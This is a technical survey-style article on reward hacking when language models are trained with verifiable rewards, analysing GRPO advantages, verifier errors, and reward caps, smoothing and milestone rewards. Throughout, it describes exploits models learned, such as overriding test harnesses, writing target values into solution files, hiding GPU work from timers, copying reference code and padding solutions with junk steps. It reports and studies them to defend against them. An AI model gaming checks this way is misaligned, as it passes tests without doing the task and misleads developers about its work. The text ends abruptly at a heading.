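# Capped, pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized rewards in training on verifiable tasks

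## How training on verifiable tasks works and where exploits come from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a program or another model can check. The model attempts a problem, the check scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks are usually in mathematics or programming, where a program can compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. A fixed check costs less and needs no human labels, and researchers widely assumed that it would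 be hard to game.

The software that checks responses often has bugs and blind spots, so it accepts some responses that fail the intended task. An exploit is a way of producing such responses. Because each update makes accepted responses more likely, a model that finds an exploit by chance early in training may come to rely on it. Developers can repair the check, or they can leave the check and the task alone and change the reward they compute from the check's output, which is called reshaping.

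### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy samples a group of independent responses to the same prompt. A verifier, which can be a program, test suite or judge model, scores each response, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training code converts these scores into advantages, which measure how far each response's score is above or below the group's average. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round samples from the updated policy.

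The standard recipe for the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Earlier systems trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. If the rewards in a group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a response with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

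$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

and every token (a word or piece of a word) in that response receives the same value. The full objective also has a clipping rule, which limits how much a single update can gain by moving a token's probability, and a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model.

If a verifier accepts two responses in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero because every reward equals the mean, and there are no differences in reward to learn from. This is known as saturation. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, discards such groups.

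Some variants drop the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the division gives extra weight to prompts that are almost always or almost never solved, because rewards in those groups vary little. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1 with it and +0.5 without. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the plain difference from the mean, and so does Olmo 3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language account of these repairs, objects that the division gives the least weight to evenly split prompts, which it says carry the most information.

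This detail matters when a developer changes the rewards. If the reward for acceptance is cut from 1 to 0.5 and the reward for rejection stays at 0, the advantages are unchanged with the division but halve without it.

### Three kinds of verifier

Olmo 3's recipe uses all the common kinds of grader: a checker for mathematical answers, test cases for code, and a language model as judge for general chat.

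An answer checker pulls the final answer out of a response and compares it with a key. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes a typical checker, which looks for an answer inside a box command and uses the last number in the text if it finds none. It then tests for equality with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and compares strings instead if that takes longer than five seconds. When such checkers err, they usually reject a right answer in an unexpected notation, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited four configurations, and by Gupta and Joshi's account they accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found that one checker could accept wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so an answer that is off by one passes whenever the key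 is 10,000 or more.

With code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests and typically gives a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. The usual error is accepting a wrong program, because the tests cover only some inputs. When researchers enlarged the tests of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. A program can also tamper with its own test. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two environments where this happens. In one, built on LeetCode programming problems, the response defines its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader executes that version. In the other, Countdown-Code, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. In the most common exploit, the model picks an easy expression and writes its value into the solution file as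 the target.

A judge model reads the response, sometimes alongside a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Judges tend to approve text that only looks like an answer, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. When the response was just a single symbol or a stock phrase that opens a chain of reasoning, with no solution, Llama-3-70B approved it 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 approved it 6.0% of the time. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting such responses.

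These tendencies do not always hold. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the verifier checks and who built it than on the kind of verifier. For instance, tests written by a language model mostly err by rejecting correct solutions.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of wrong responses that get through. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of right responses that do, which makes it one minus the false-negative rate. Youden's J combines them:

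$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that guesses at random has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.50.

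With rewards of 0 and 1, J is also the average gap in reward between a right response and a wrong one. That makes it the strength of the training signal, provided the errors are random. Rad and colleagues turned this into an equation for the probability $p$ of a wrong response:

$$\dot{p} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy produces both right and wrong responses, so the sign of J alone determines whether the share of wrong responses falls towards zero or rises towards one. Training with a verifier that has J = 0.3 should therefore reach the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but more slowly.

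Their experiments, which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise, reproduced the switch at J = 0. The evidence for the equal endpoint is weaker. Gupta and Joshi tabulate results from this work in which training at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. The theory assumes infinite training time, whereas real runs are finite.

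The larger limitation is the assumption that verifier errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword, a format, or closeness to the right number. If a verifier accepts every wrong answer with a probability of 20%, all wrong answers have the same expected reward, so the policy has no exploit to learn. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts exactly those wrong answers that contain the word "Certainly", and that 20% of them do at the start. The initial error rate is the same, but the policy can learn to use the word more often to get more reward, which raises the false-positive rate. Systematic false negatives can instead become rarer, because a policy can learn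 to avoid whatever triggers them. In the paper's controlled runs, systematic false positives led to outcomes ranging from a plateau to total collapse, and the initial error rate did not predict which outcome occurred.

A policy can find an exploit without access to the verifier's source code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately buggy verifiers, including one that accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere before the actual final answer. A search using only the rewards found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on the mathematics tasks, and within four queries in all 100. The search drew from a fixed pool of response templates, which makes discovery much easier than it would be for a model writing freely. But a policy finds exploits by the same process, sampling responses and then producing more of the kind that earned reward.

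### Why change the reward and not the environment

If a developer knows about an exploit and can close it, closing it is usually better. Gupta and Joshi cite two cases. In one, hardening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without any loss of task success. In the other, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

Ray searches for undiscovered exploits before training by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of adversarial responses and looking for those that a loose verifier accepts and a strict one rejects. His strict verifiers ended with a false-positive rate of zero on the generated cases, but he cautions that training may well produce other cases.

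Li and colleagues observe that a stronger check, such as a full test suite, usually exists but takes too many resources to run on every response. Patches can also be faulty. In one audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Some checks have no exact version. A stricter rule often recognizes fewer formats. When Ray replaced a widely used mathematics checker with a stricter one, the false positives on his test cases disappeared, but the share of responses the checker could parse fell from 90% to 76%. Open-ended chat has no answer key. Even Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People must judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

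Several kinds of reward reshaping are meant to address the problems that remain after such repairs. A cap sets an upper limit on the reward a response can earn. KL penalties reduce the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. Pessimistic ensembles score each response with several verifiers or reward models and use a value near the lowest. A special rule can set the reward when the verdict is uncertain because an answer is ambiguous or the judges disagree. Finally, a separate detector can trigger a deduction when it finds signs of an exploit.

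### One prompt in numbers

Suppose that on one prompt, the reference model solves the task honestly 10% of the time, uses an exploit 2% of the time and fails 88% of the time. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for an honest solution or an exploit and 0 for a failure. The true reward, which only a perfect check could give, is 1 for an honest solution and 0 otherwise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same division into correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and its analysis also has no false negatives.

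At the start, the average verifier reward is 0.12 and the average true reward is 0.10. The hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, is therefore 2/12, or about 17%. The verifier is excellent by the usual measure, with J ≈ 0.98, because it accepts every right response and only 2 of every 90 wrong ones.

In a group of 16 responses, the chance that at least one is an exploit is about 28%. With the 64 responses per question that *DeepSeekMath* sampled, it is about 73%. If a group of 16 contains two honest solutions, one exploit and 13 failures, GRPO gives each of the three accepted responses an advantage of about +2.08, so it reinforces the exploit as strongly as each honest solution. If the exploit is the only accepted response, its advantage rises to about +3.87. GRPO therefore reinforces an uncaught exploit most strongly when few other responses in its group pass,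 as Li and colleagues also point out, and this happens on hard prompts.

Suppose that after some training the policy still solves the task 10% of the time but now uses the exploit 60% of the time. The average verifier reward has risen from 0.12 to 0.70, while the true reward has not changed. The false-positive rate is now 60 out of 90, and J has dropped to 0.33, even though the verifier is the same. J depends on both the verifier and the policy, so a value measured before training describes the verifier with the policy at that time.

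Moya and colleagues identify a way this growth can reinforce itself. Exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share strengthens the push toward them. A second term strengthens it further if the changes that favour honest solutions over failures also favour exploits over honest solutions. If those changes favour honest solutions over exploits instead, the term weakens the push and can even reverse it. Moya and colleagues also prove that a defence that uses only the prompts, responses and verdicts cannot guarantee that exploits become rarer while honest solutions do not, because the same record would arise if the exploits and honest solutions were swapped. Such a defence can still succeed, but only if exploits happen to differ from honest work in some way it can use, such as being rarer in the reference model.

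A defence applied to this prompt could do one of three things. It could remove the incentive, so that the exploit gets no more reward than a failure and the updates stop reinforcing it. It could leave the exploit with a higher reward than a failure but limit its final frequency, so that it levels off at, say, 15% however long training continues. Or it could only delay the exploit, so that it reaches, say, 60% at step 1,000 instead of step 200. The frequency at step 100 may be 2% in all three cases, so to tell a limit from a delay, a developer needs either a much longer run or a calculation of which policy the reshaped reward eventually favours.

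## Capping scores that have no natural ceiling

Some checks return a numerical score rather than pass or fail. For example, a program that passes its tests may earn extra points for running faster than a reference program, and a judge of mathematical reasoning may score every step and add up the scores. These scores have no natural maximum, so a single exploit can score many times higher than a legitimate solution. The simplest remedy is to cap the reward at some limit $c$, so that a score of $r$ earns a reward of $\min(r, c)$.

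Absurdly large scores occur in practice. KernelBench tests models on 250 workloads for which they must write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). One task is to write a faster ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so ReLU left them unchanged, and GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports a speedup of 374 times for this program, the highest in the benchmark. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups above 1,000 times for programs that returned saved results from an earlier run.

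### One outlier in a group of eight

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one task. Two legitimate programs score 2, one exploit scores 100, and five programs fail and score 0. The table gives the advantage of each kind of program, which is its score minus the group's mean score.

| Cap | Mean reward | Honest program | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | −11 | +87 | −13 |
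| 12 | 2 | 0 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.875 | +1.125 | +2.125 | −0.875 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

Without a cap, the exploit raises the mean so much that the two honest programs get negative advantages. The update then pushes their probability down almost as strongly as that of the five broken programs. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, shrinks the advantages to −0.33 for the honest programs, +2.64 for the exploit and −0.40 for the broken programs, but doesn't change their signs.

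For any cap $c$ from 2 to 100, an honest program has an advantage of $(12-c)/8$ and the exploit has an advantage of $(7c-4)/8$. Any cap below 12 therefore makes the honest program's advantage positive again, which is a large improvement. But the exploit's lead over the honest program is $c-2$, which disappears only when the cap is at or below what honest work earns.

At that point the cap also stops rewarding improvements in honest work. With a cap of 2, an honest program that scores 3 gets the same reward as one that scores 2. Raising the cap to 3 rewards the improvement, but the exploit then gets more reward than the honest program that scores 2. No single cap suits a whole training set, because the best honest score may be 1.1 on one task and 60 on another. Even a perfectly placed cap only gives the exploit and honest work the same reward.

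### Step scores that add up

Limiting each score separately does little if the policy can collect an unlimited number of them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* with a process reward model, a network that rates each step of a solution between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that uses a separate network, the critic, to predict rewards. The policy's reward was the sum of its step ratings plus a success reward for a correct final answer.

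The policy learned to pad the ends of its solutions with steps containing a single word or an emoji. The process reward model scored some of these steps as low as 0.12, but each still added to the total. One padded solution had a total reward of 146.42, and since no step can earn more than 1, it must have had at least 147 steps. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.90% before training. It fell to 11.16% after one pass through the data, whereas training on the success reward alone raised it to 30.58%.

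Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from the rating $p_k$ of step $k$ and pays nothing above zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, Clip gives steps rated 0.93 and 0.98 a reward of 0, and a junk step rated 0.12 a reward of −0.78. Repeating a good step therefore gains nothing, and adding a junk step lowers the total reward. Because the cap is set at the level of ordinary good work, Clip can teach a policy to avoid bad steps but not to prefer an excellent step to a good one.

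The second repair, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring ratings. In a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no rating because the success reward already covers it. When the training code adds up these rewards, each rating after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only $p_1$ remains. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the final step give rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which sum to 0.9. If the policy repeats the second step a hundred times and each copy is also rated 0.8, each extra copy earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the sum is still 0.9. Similarly, the step rewards from any step $k$ to the end sum to $p_k$, however many steps follow. But Delta does not correct the ratings, so a trivial step rated 0.98 still gets more credit at its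 own position than a difficult one rated 0.7.

Clip brought accuracy to 30.30%, Delta to 30.68% and the two together to 31.44%. Bounding the step rewards thus fully reversed the drop to 11.16%, but even the best result was less than one point above the result from ignoring the process reward model. On five other models, adding the bounded step rewards to the success reward raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points on four and lowered it by 0.4 on the fifth.

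Milder measures failed. Standardizing the step ratings only delayed the decline, giving 29.66% after the second pass through the data and 12.36% after the fifth. Gao and colleagues also tried applying a fixed penalty per step and dividing the ratings by the number of steps. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both methods could still score the padded version higher than the original.

### A ceiling that the reward approaches gradually

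A hard cap pays in full up to the limit and nothing beyond it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced it with a smooth curve. They worked with reward models for dialogue, whose scores are also unbounded. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ responses from the reference model:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

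A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One point above the reference gets 0.73, three points above gets 0.95, and ten points above gets 0.99995. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is where training starts, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. Applying the same curve to the raw score, without subtracting the reference score, did much worse. A single reference response worked about as well as ten.

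In the group of eight, with a failed program as the reference, the rewards become 0.88 for honest work, 1.00 for the exploit and 0.50 for failures. The advantages are +0.22, +0.34 and −0.16. Honest work has a positive advantage and the exploit's lead falls to 0.12, while a program that honestly scores 3 would still earn 0.07 more than one that scores 2. This is a better compromise than a hard cap at 3, but the exploit still earns the highest reward because any curve that always rises preserves the ranking of the scores.

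Two experiments by Fu and colleagues support capping rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, varying the reward ceiling in one experiment, with caps such as $\min(r, 5.0)$, and the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in the other. They measured the win rate, meaning the share of test prompts on which another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answer to the answer from the model before reinforcement learning. Lowering the ceiling reduced the reward model's score and improved the win rate, and a stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

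They then compared PAR with other methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, using a length-adjusted win rate. The policy trained without reshaping had a win rate of 0.1%, compared with 70.81% for PAR and 66.98% for rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave a win rate of 0.0%, and the average response length grew from 899 to 3,096. A likely reason is that the clipping limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. This makes a moving cap more suspect than a fixed one. Min–max scaling also uses running values, but it keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which may explain why it did better.

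It is doubtful how much of this carries over to verifiable tasks. All the data was dialogue, and Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to a steadier critic, since large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic. Their theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, but at their setting of 0.999 the bound is a million, so the argument depends on the experiments. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without reshaping. Score and quality also diverged with PAR, but the win rate ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, unshaped training finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81.

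When they extended PPO training to a second pass through the data, the win rate held up under PAR but declined under min–max scaling. They say PAR "delays the onset of reward hacking" and present its main benefit as a longer window in which to stop training. It did little for the best checkpoint's win rate. They also found that the reward model's preference score stopped tracking real quality above about 0.8, which a response reaches when it scores 1.4 points above the reference. Above that level, PAR still gives more reward for higher scores, but the increases get smaller.

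### Speed rewards for GPU kernels

Most graded rewards on verifiable tasks come from GPU kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Developers write many of them in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The verifier checks a kernel's output against a reference written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and then times both. The speedup $s$ is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

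*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) rewarded a correct kernel with $0.3 + s$, where $s$ is a speed term with no upper limit, and gave an incorrect kernel zero. Most later systems limit the speed term.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, had a strong reason to do so. In their first training runs, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited the timer, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. Among other repairs they introduced reward smoothing, which first standardizes the reward and then clips it:

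$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\ -1.5,\ 1.5\right)$$

The order of these two operations matters because the exploit can inflate the mean before it is clipped. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group of eight, clipping lowers the exploit's value from 2.64 to 1.5 but leaves honest work at −0.33. *CUDA-L1* then normalizes again within the group, as GRPO requires, which returns the exploit to +2.64 and puts honest work at −0.31, so the clipping has almost no effect. The rule works better if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a wider pool of rewards in which outliers are rare, since it then acts like an ordinary cap. *CUDA-L1* says only that they are the mean and standard deviation of "the reward distribution", which could mean either. It justifies the limit by arguing that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, although the limit applies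 to standard deviations, not speedups.

Taking the logarithm first is a cleaner approach. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, pay a correct kernel

$$R_{\text{speed}} = \text{clip}(\log_2 s,\ -0.5,\ 4.0)$$

Mahmud and colleagues award one point for each doubling of speed, up to 4 points for a 16-fold speedup, so a 374-fold speedup also earns 4. They cite stability and the influence of outliers as reasons for the cap. If the scores in the group of eight are speedups, honest kernels earn 1 and the exploit earns 4. With failures still at 0, the honest kernels have a barely positive advantage of +0.25, while the exploit has +3.25. Mahmud and colleagues also deduct 2 points for a kernel that compiles but fails every test. If all five failures are of this kind, the advantages rise to +1.5 and +4.5. The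 deduction helps the honest kernels considerably, but the exploit still leads by 3 points. The researchers set the KL coefficient to zero, so no KL penalty supplements the cap.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's processors, gives 0.4 points for compiling, 1.0 for correctness and at most 1.5 for speed. The speed term is $\min(0.375(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5)$, which reaches its limit at a fourfold speedup. Typical speedups in training stay well below that, and the exact value of the cap made little difference to the results, as one would expect if few kernels reach it. An exploit that reaches the cap therefore still scores higher than a typical legitimate kernel.

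*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the continuous speed score with four fixed rewards. An incorrect kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets at least 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel's running time is more than 5% below that of ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it is also more than 5% below that of torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer. Because 3 is the maximum, a kernel that beats both by 6% gets the same reward as one that runs a hundred times as fast.

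The table compares the values these rewards assign to a real twofold speedup and a false hundredfold one. It omits the smaller terms for code structure and timing variance in Mahmud and colleagues' reward.

| Reward | Speed term stops growing at | Honest, 2× | Exploit, 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | No limit | 2.3 | 100.3 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 16× | 1 | 4 |
| *AMDKernelVault* | 4× | 1.775 | 2.9 |
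| Dai and colleagues | Just over 1.05× against both baselines | 3 | 3 |

Only the last design produces a tie, and only on tasks where the policy can beat both baselines without the exploit. On a hard task where legitimate kernels are correct but slow, they earn 1 and the exploit earns 3.

Dai and colleagues also trained a second model with the raw speedup over torch.compile as its reward, leaving everything else unchanged. On KernelBench, 60.4% of that model's kernels beat torch.compile, compared with 96.8% for the model trained on the coarser milestone reward. The average speedup (a geometric mean over correct kernels) was 1.25 times with the raw reward and 2.11 times with the milestones. They argue that raw speedups are noisy and favour tasks that are easy to accelerate, while milestones put all tasks on the same scale. The result is good evidence against raw speedup as a reward. It is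 weaker evidence that caps prevent exploits, because both models trained under the same rules against cheating, and because the milestones change the scale and steps of the reward as well as its ceiling.

### What a cap erases

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, directly measured how much a plain cap worsens results. They kept Qwen3-8B's weights fixed and used a reward model's scores to favour some continuations over others as it wrote. They treated the reward model as a stand-in for what the user wants, so higher average scores counted as better results.

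With a steering method called Controlled Decoding, the unsteered model averaged 2.95, and steering with the uncapped reward raised this to 3.10. Steering with the capped reward, $\min(r, B)$, gave 2.96, so the cap removed nearly all of the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the capped reward giving the same value to every response above the cap, even when the user would strictly prefer one to another that is merely acceptable. With a second method, ARGS, the capped reward did slightly better than the uncapped one, scoring 3.29 against 3.26.

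Their own theory complicates this explanation, because the theoretically best reward also treats all good responses alike. They prove that when a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point, the reward between 0 and $B$ that gives the user the best results has only two levels. It gives $B$ to every response whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The right threshold differs from prompt to prompt and equals the average value that the steered model ends up delivering. This reward does better than a plain cap because it uses its full range to separate responses that are better than the model's average from those that are worse, whereas a fixed cap may fall anywhere in relation to the responses the model produces.

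In practice, Wang and colleagues found the two-level reward too sensitive near its threshold and replaced it with a sigmoid centred there. The sigmoid scored 3.37 with Controlled Decoding and 3.40 with ARGS, the best result in both cases. The milestones of Dai and colleagues are similar, since beating a competent baseline is a threshold that adjusts to each task. So a reward can ignore many differences between responses if it keeps the ones that matter for the task. But these results assume that the score reflects true value. When an exploit has a high score and no value, the threshold that works best for honest responses gives the exploit the full reward.

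### Kernel exploits that needed rules

A cap doesn't stop exploits that earn ordinary scores, as many kernel exploits do. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, it often copied the PyTorch reference or wrapped it in an error handler. A copy runs about as fast as the original, so it scores roughly 1.3, far below any reasonable cap. On tasks where every genuine attempt failed, the copy was the only response with a positive reward, so normalization reinforced it heavily. A stronger base model copied less but took a subtler shortcut, rewriting only simple operations and leaving expensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers responded with a format rule that gives zero reward to any response that uses PyTorch's functional operators.

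*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits, several of this kind. In one, the program calls the standard operator and passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In another, the program defines a kernel but never runs it.

Dai and colleagues needed rules too, even though their reward cannot exceed 3. Any correct kernel earns at least 1 and a failure earns −1, so the agent could have safely gained 2 points over a failure by calling the reference. They blocked such calls while the kernel runs and gave the agent no web search. They also used file permissions to stop it from editing the scripts that test and time its work, checked outputs on five random inputs, and made the timer wait for the processor to finish.

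The timer exploit in *CUDA-L1* moved computation to a parallel stream that the timer did not measure. Instructions in the prompt did not stop it, so the team changed the timer to wait for all streams. Other kernels returned an object that postponed the computation until after timing ended, reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task, or reused cached results. The team added checks that the output was a real, fully computed array, and a second model that inspected suspicious jumps in reward using a database of past exploits. When a speedup exceeded 3, they measured it again on another processor and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors, but an exploit will usually distort the second measurement too.

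Such behaviour is common even without training on the reward. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 kernels, computed in lower precision than the task required and converted the result back. This can produce a believable speedup, and a cap would not lower its score.

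*MusaCoder* (2026) goes further than a cap by treating an anomalous speedup as a failure. Unlike a cap, this can rank an exploit below honest work, because the reward drops when the score gets too high. It also risks rejecting real speedups. A rule that failed every speedup above 50 would reject a kernel in *CUDA-L1* that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix and runs 64 times as fast as the reference because it skips all the multiplications by zero.

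## Why a cap fails when the exploit already earns the maximum score

A cap can reduce an exploit's reward when the task is scored on speed. But most verifiers for mathematics and programming only pass or fail a response, so an honest solution and an exploit both earn the maximum reward of 1, and any cap would still reward them equally.

### What a cap does to pass/fail rewards

A cap $c$ between 0 and 1 lowers the reward for acceptance from 1 to $c$ and leaves the reward for rejection at 0. This is the same as multiplying every reward by $c$. The group's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ shrink by the same factor, so under GRPO the factor cancels:

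$$A_i' = \frac{c\,r_i - c\,m}{c\,s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s} = A_i$$

The table applies this to the earlier group of 16, which contained two honest solutions, one exploit and 13 failures.

| Cap | Accepted, with division by $s$ | Rejected, with division by $s$ | Accepted, without division | Rejected, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.08 | −0.48 | +0.81 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | +2.08 | −0.48 | +0.41 | −0.09 |
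| 0.1 | +2.08 | −0.48 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, even a cap of 0.01 lowers the advantage of the accepted responses only from 2.08 to 2.03.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in training language-model agents that earned a small bonus based on their own predictions. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, only the bonus varied, so the division restored it to full strength no matter how small its weight was. In one run, the researchers gradually reduced the weight, but training still collapsed when the weight had fallen to about 0.068.

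A cap does shrink the update if the code doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass/fail rewards, the update from one prompt is a length multiplied by a direction, which leads away from the average rejected response and towards the average accepted one. The length depends on $s$ with the division and on $s^2$ without it. A cap turns $s^2$ into $c\,s^2$ but leaves the direction unchanged. In the group of 16, the exploit makes up a third of the accepted responses at any cap, so the policy takes smaller steps in the same direction, as it would with a lower learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale updates by their recent typical size, undo much of this slowdown.

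Multiplying the reward can be useful if the multiplier varies from prompt to prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, want a policy to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts, so they shift training effort towards hard prompts. Their theory multiplies the reward for acceptance by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate the policy should end up with on that prompt. For $k = 4$, the multiplier is about 2.9 when $p$ is 10% and 0.004 when $p$ is 90%. But all accepted responses to a prompt, including exploits, get the same multiplier.

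### Why no other function of the score breaks the tie

If a developer replaces the cap with another function $f$, accepted responses receive $f(1)$ and rejected ones receive $f(0)$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes $f(0)$, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. If $f(1)$ is larger, the advantages are the same as before. If $f(0)$ is larger, training favours rejected responses, and if the two are equal, the advantages are zero and the model stops learning from the reward. Smooth curves and logarithms used to compress graded scores keep $f(1)$ larger, so they don't change GRPO training on a pass/fail task.

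The argument extends to graded scores. If the reward depends only on the score, equal scores get equal rewards. If the reward also never decreases as the score rises, an exploit that scores at least as high as an honest response gets at least as much reward. A rule that rejects implausibly high scores is an exception, but it misses exploits with plausible scores.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that capping reward could prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies", but not a cleaning robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no dirt, it earns the maximum reward with its eyes closed.

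The training objective doesn't separate the two kinds of response either. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with pass/fail rewards maximizes a rising function of the probability of acceptance. As Moya and colleagues point out, this objective doesn't depend on how that probability divides between honest solutions and exploits. A policy that solves the example prompt honestly 10% of the time and exploits it 60% of the time scores the same as one that solves it honestly 70% of the time and never exploits it.

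### What decides between tied responses

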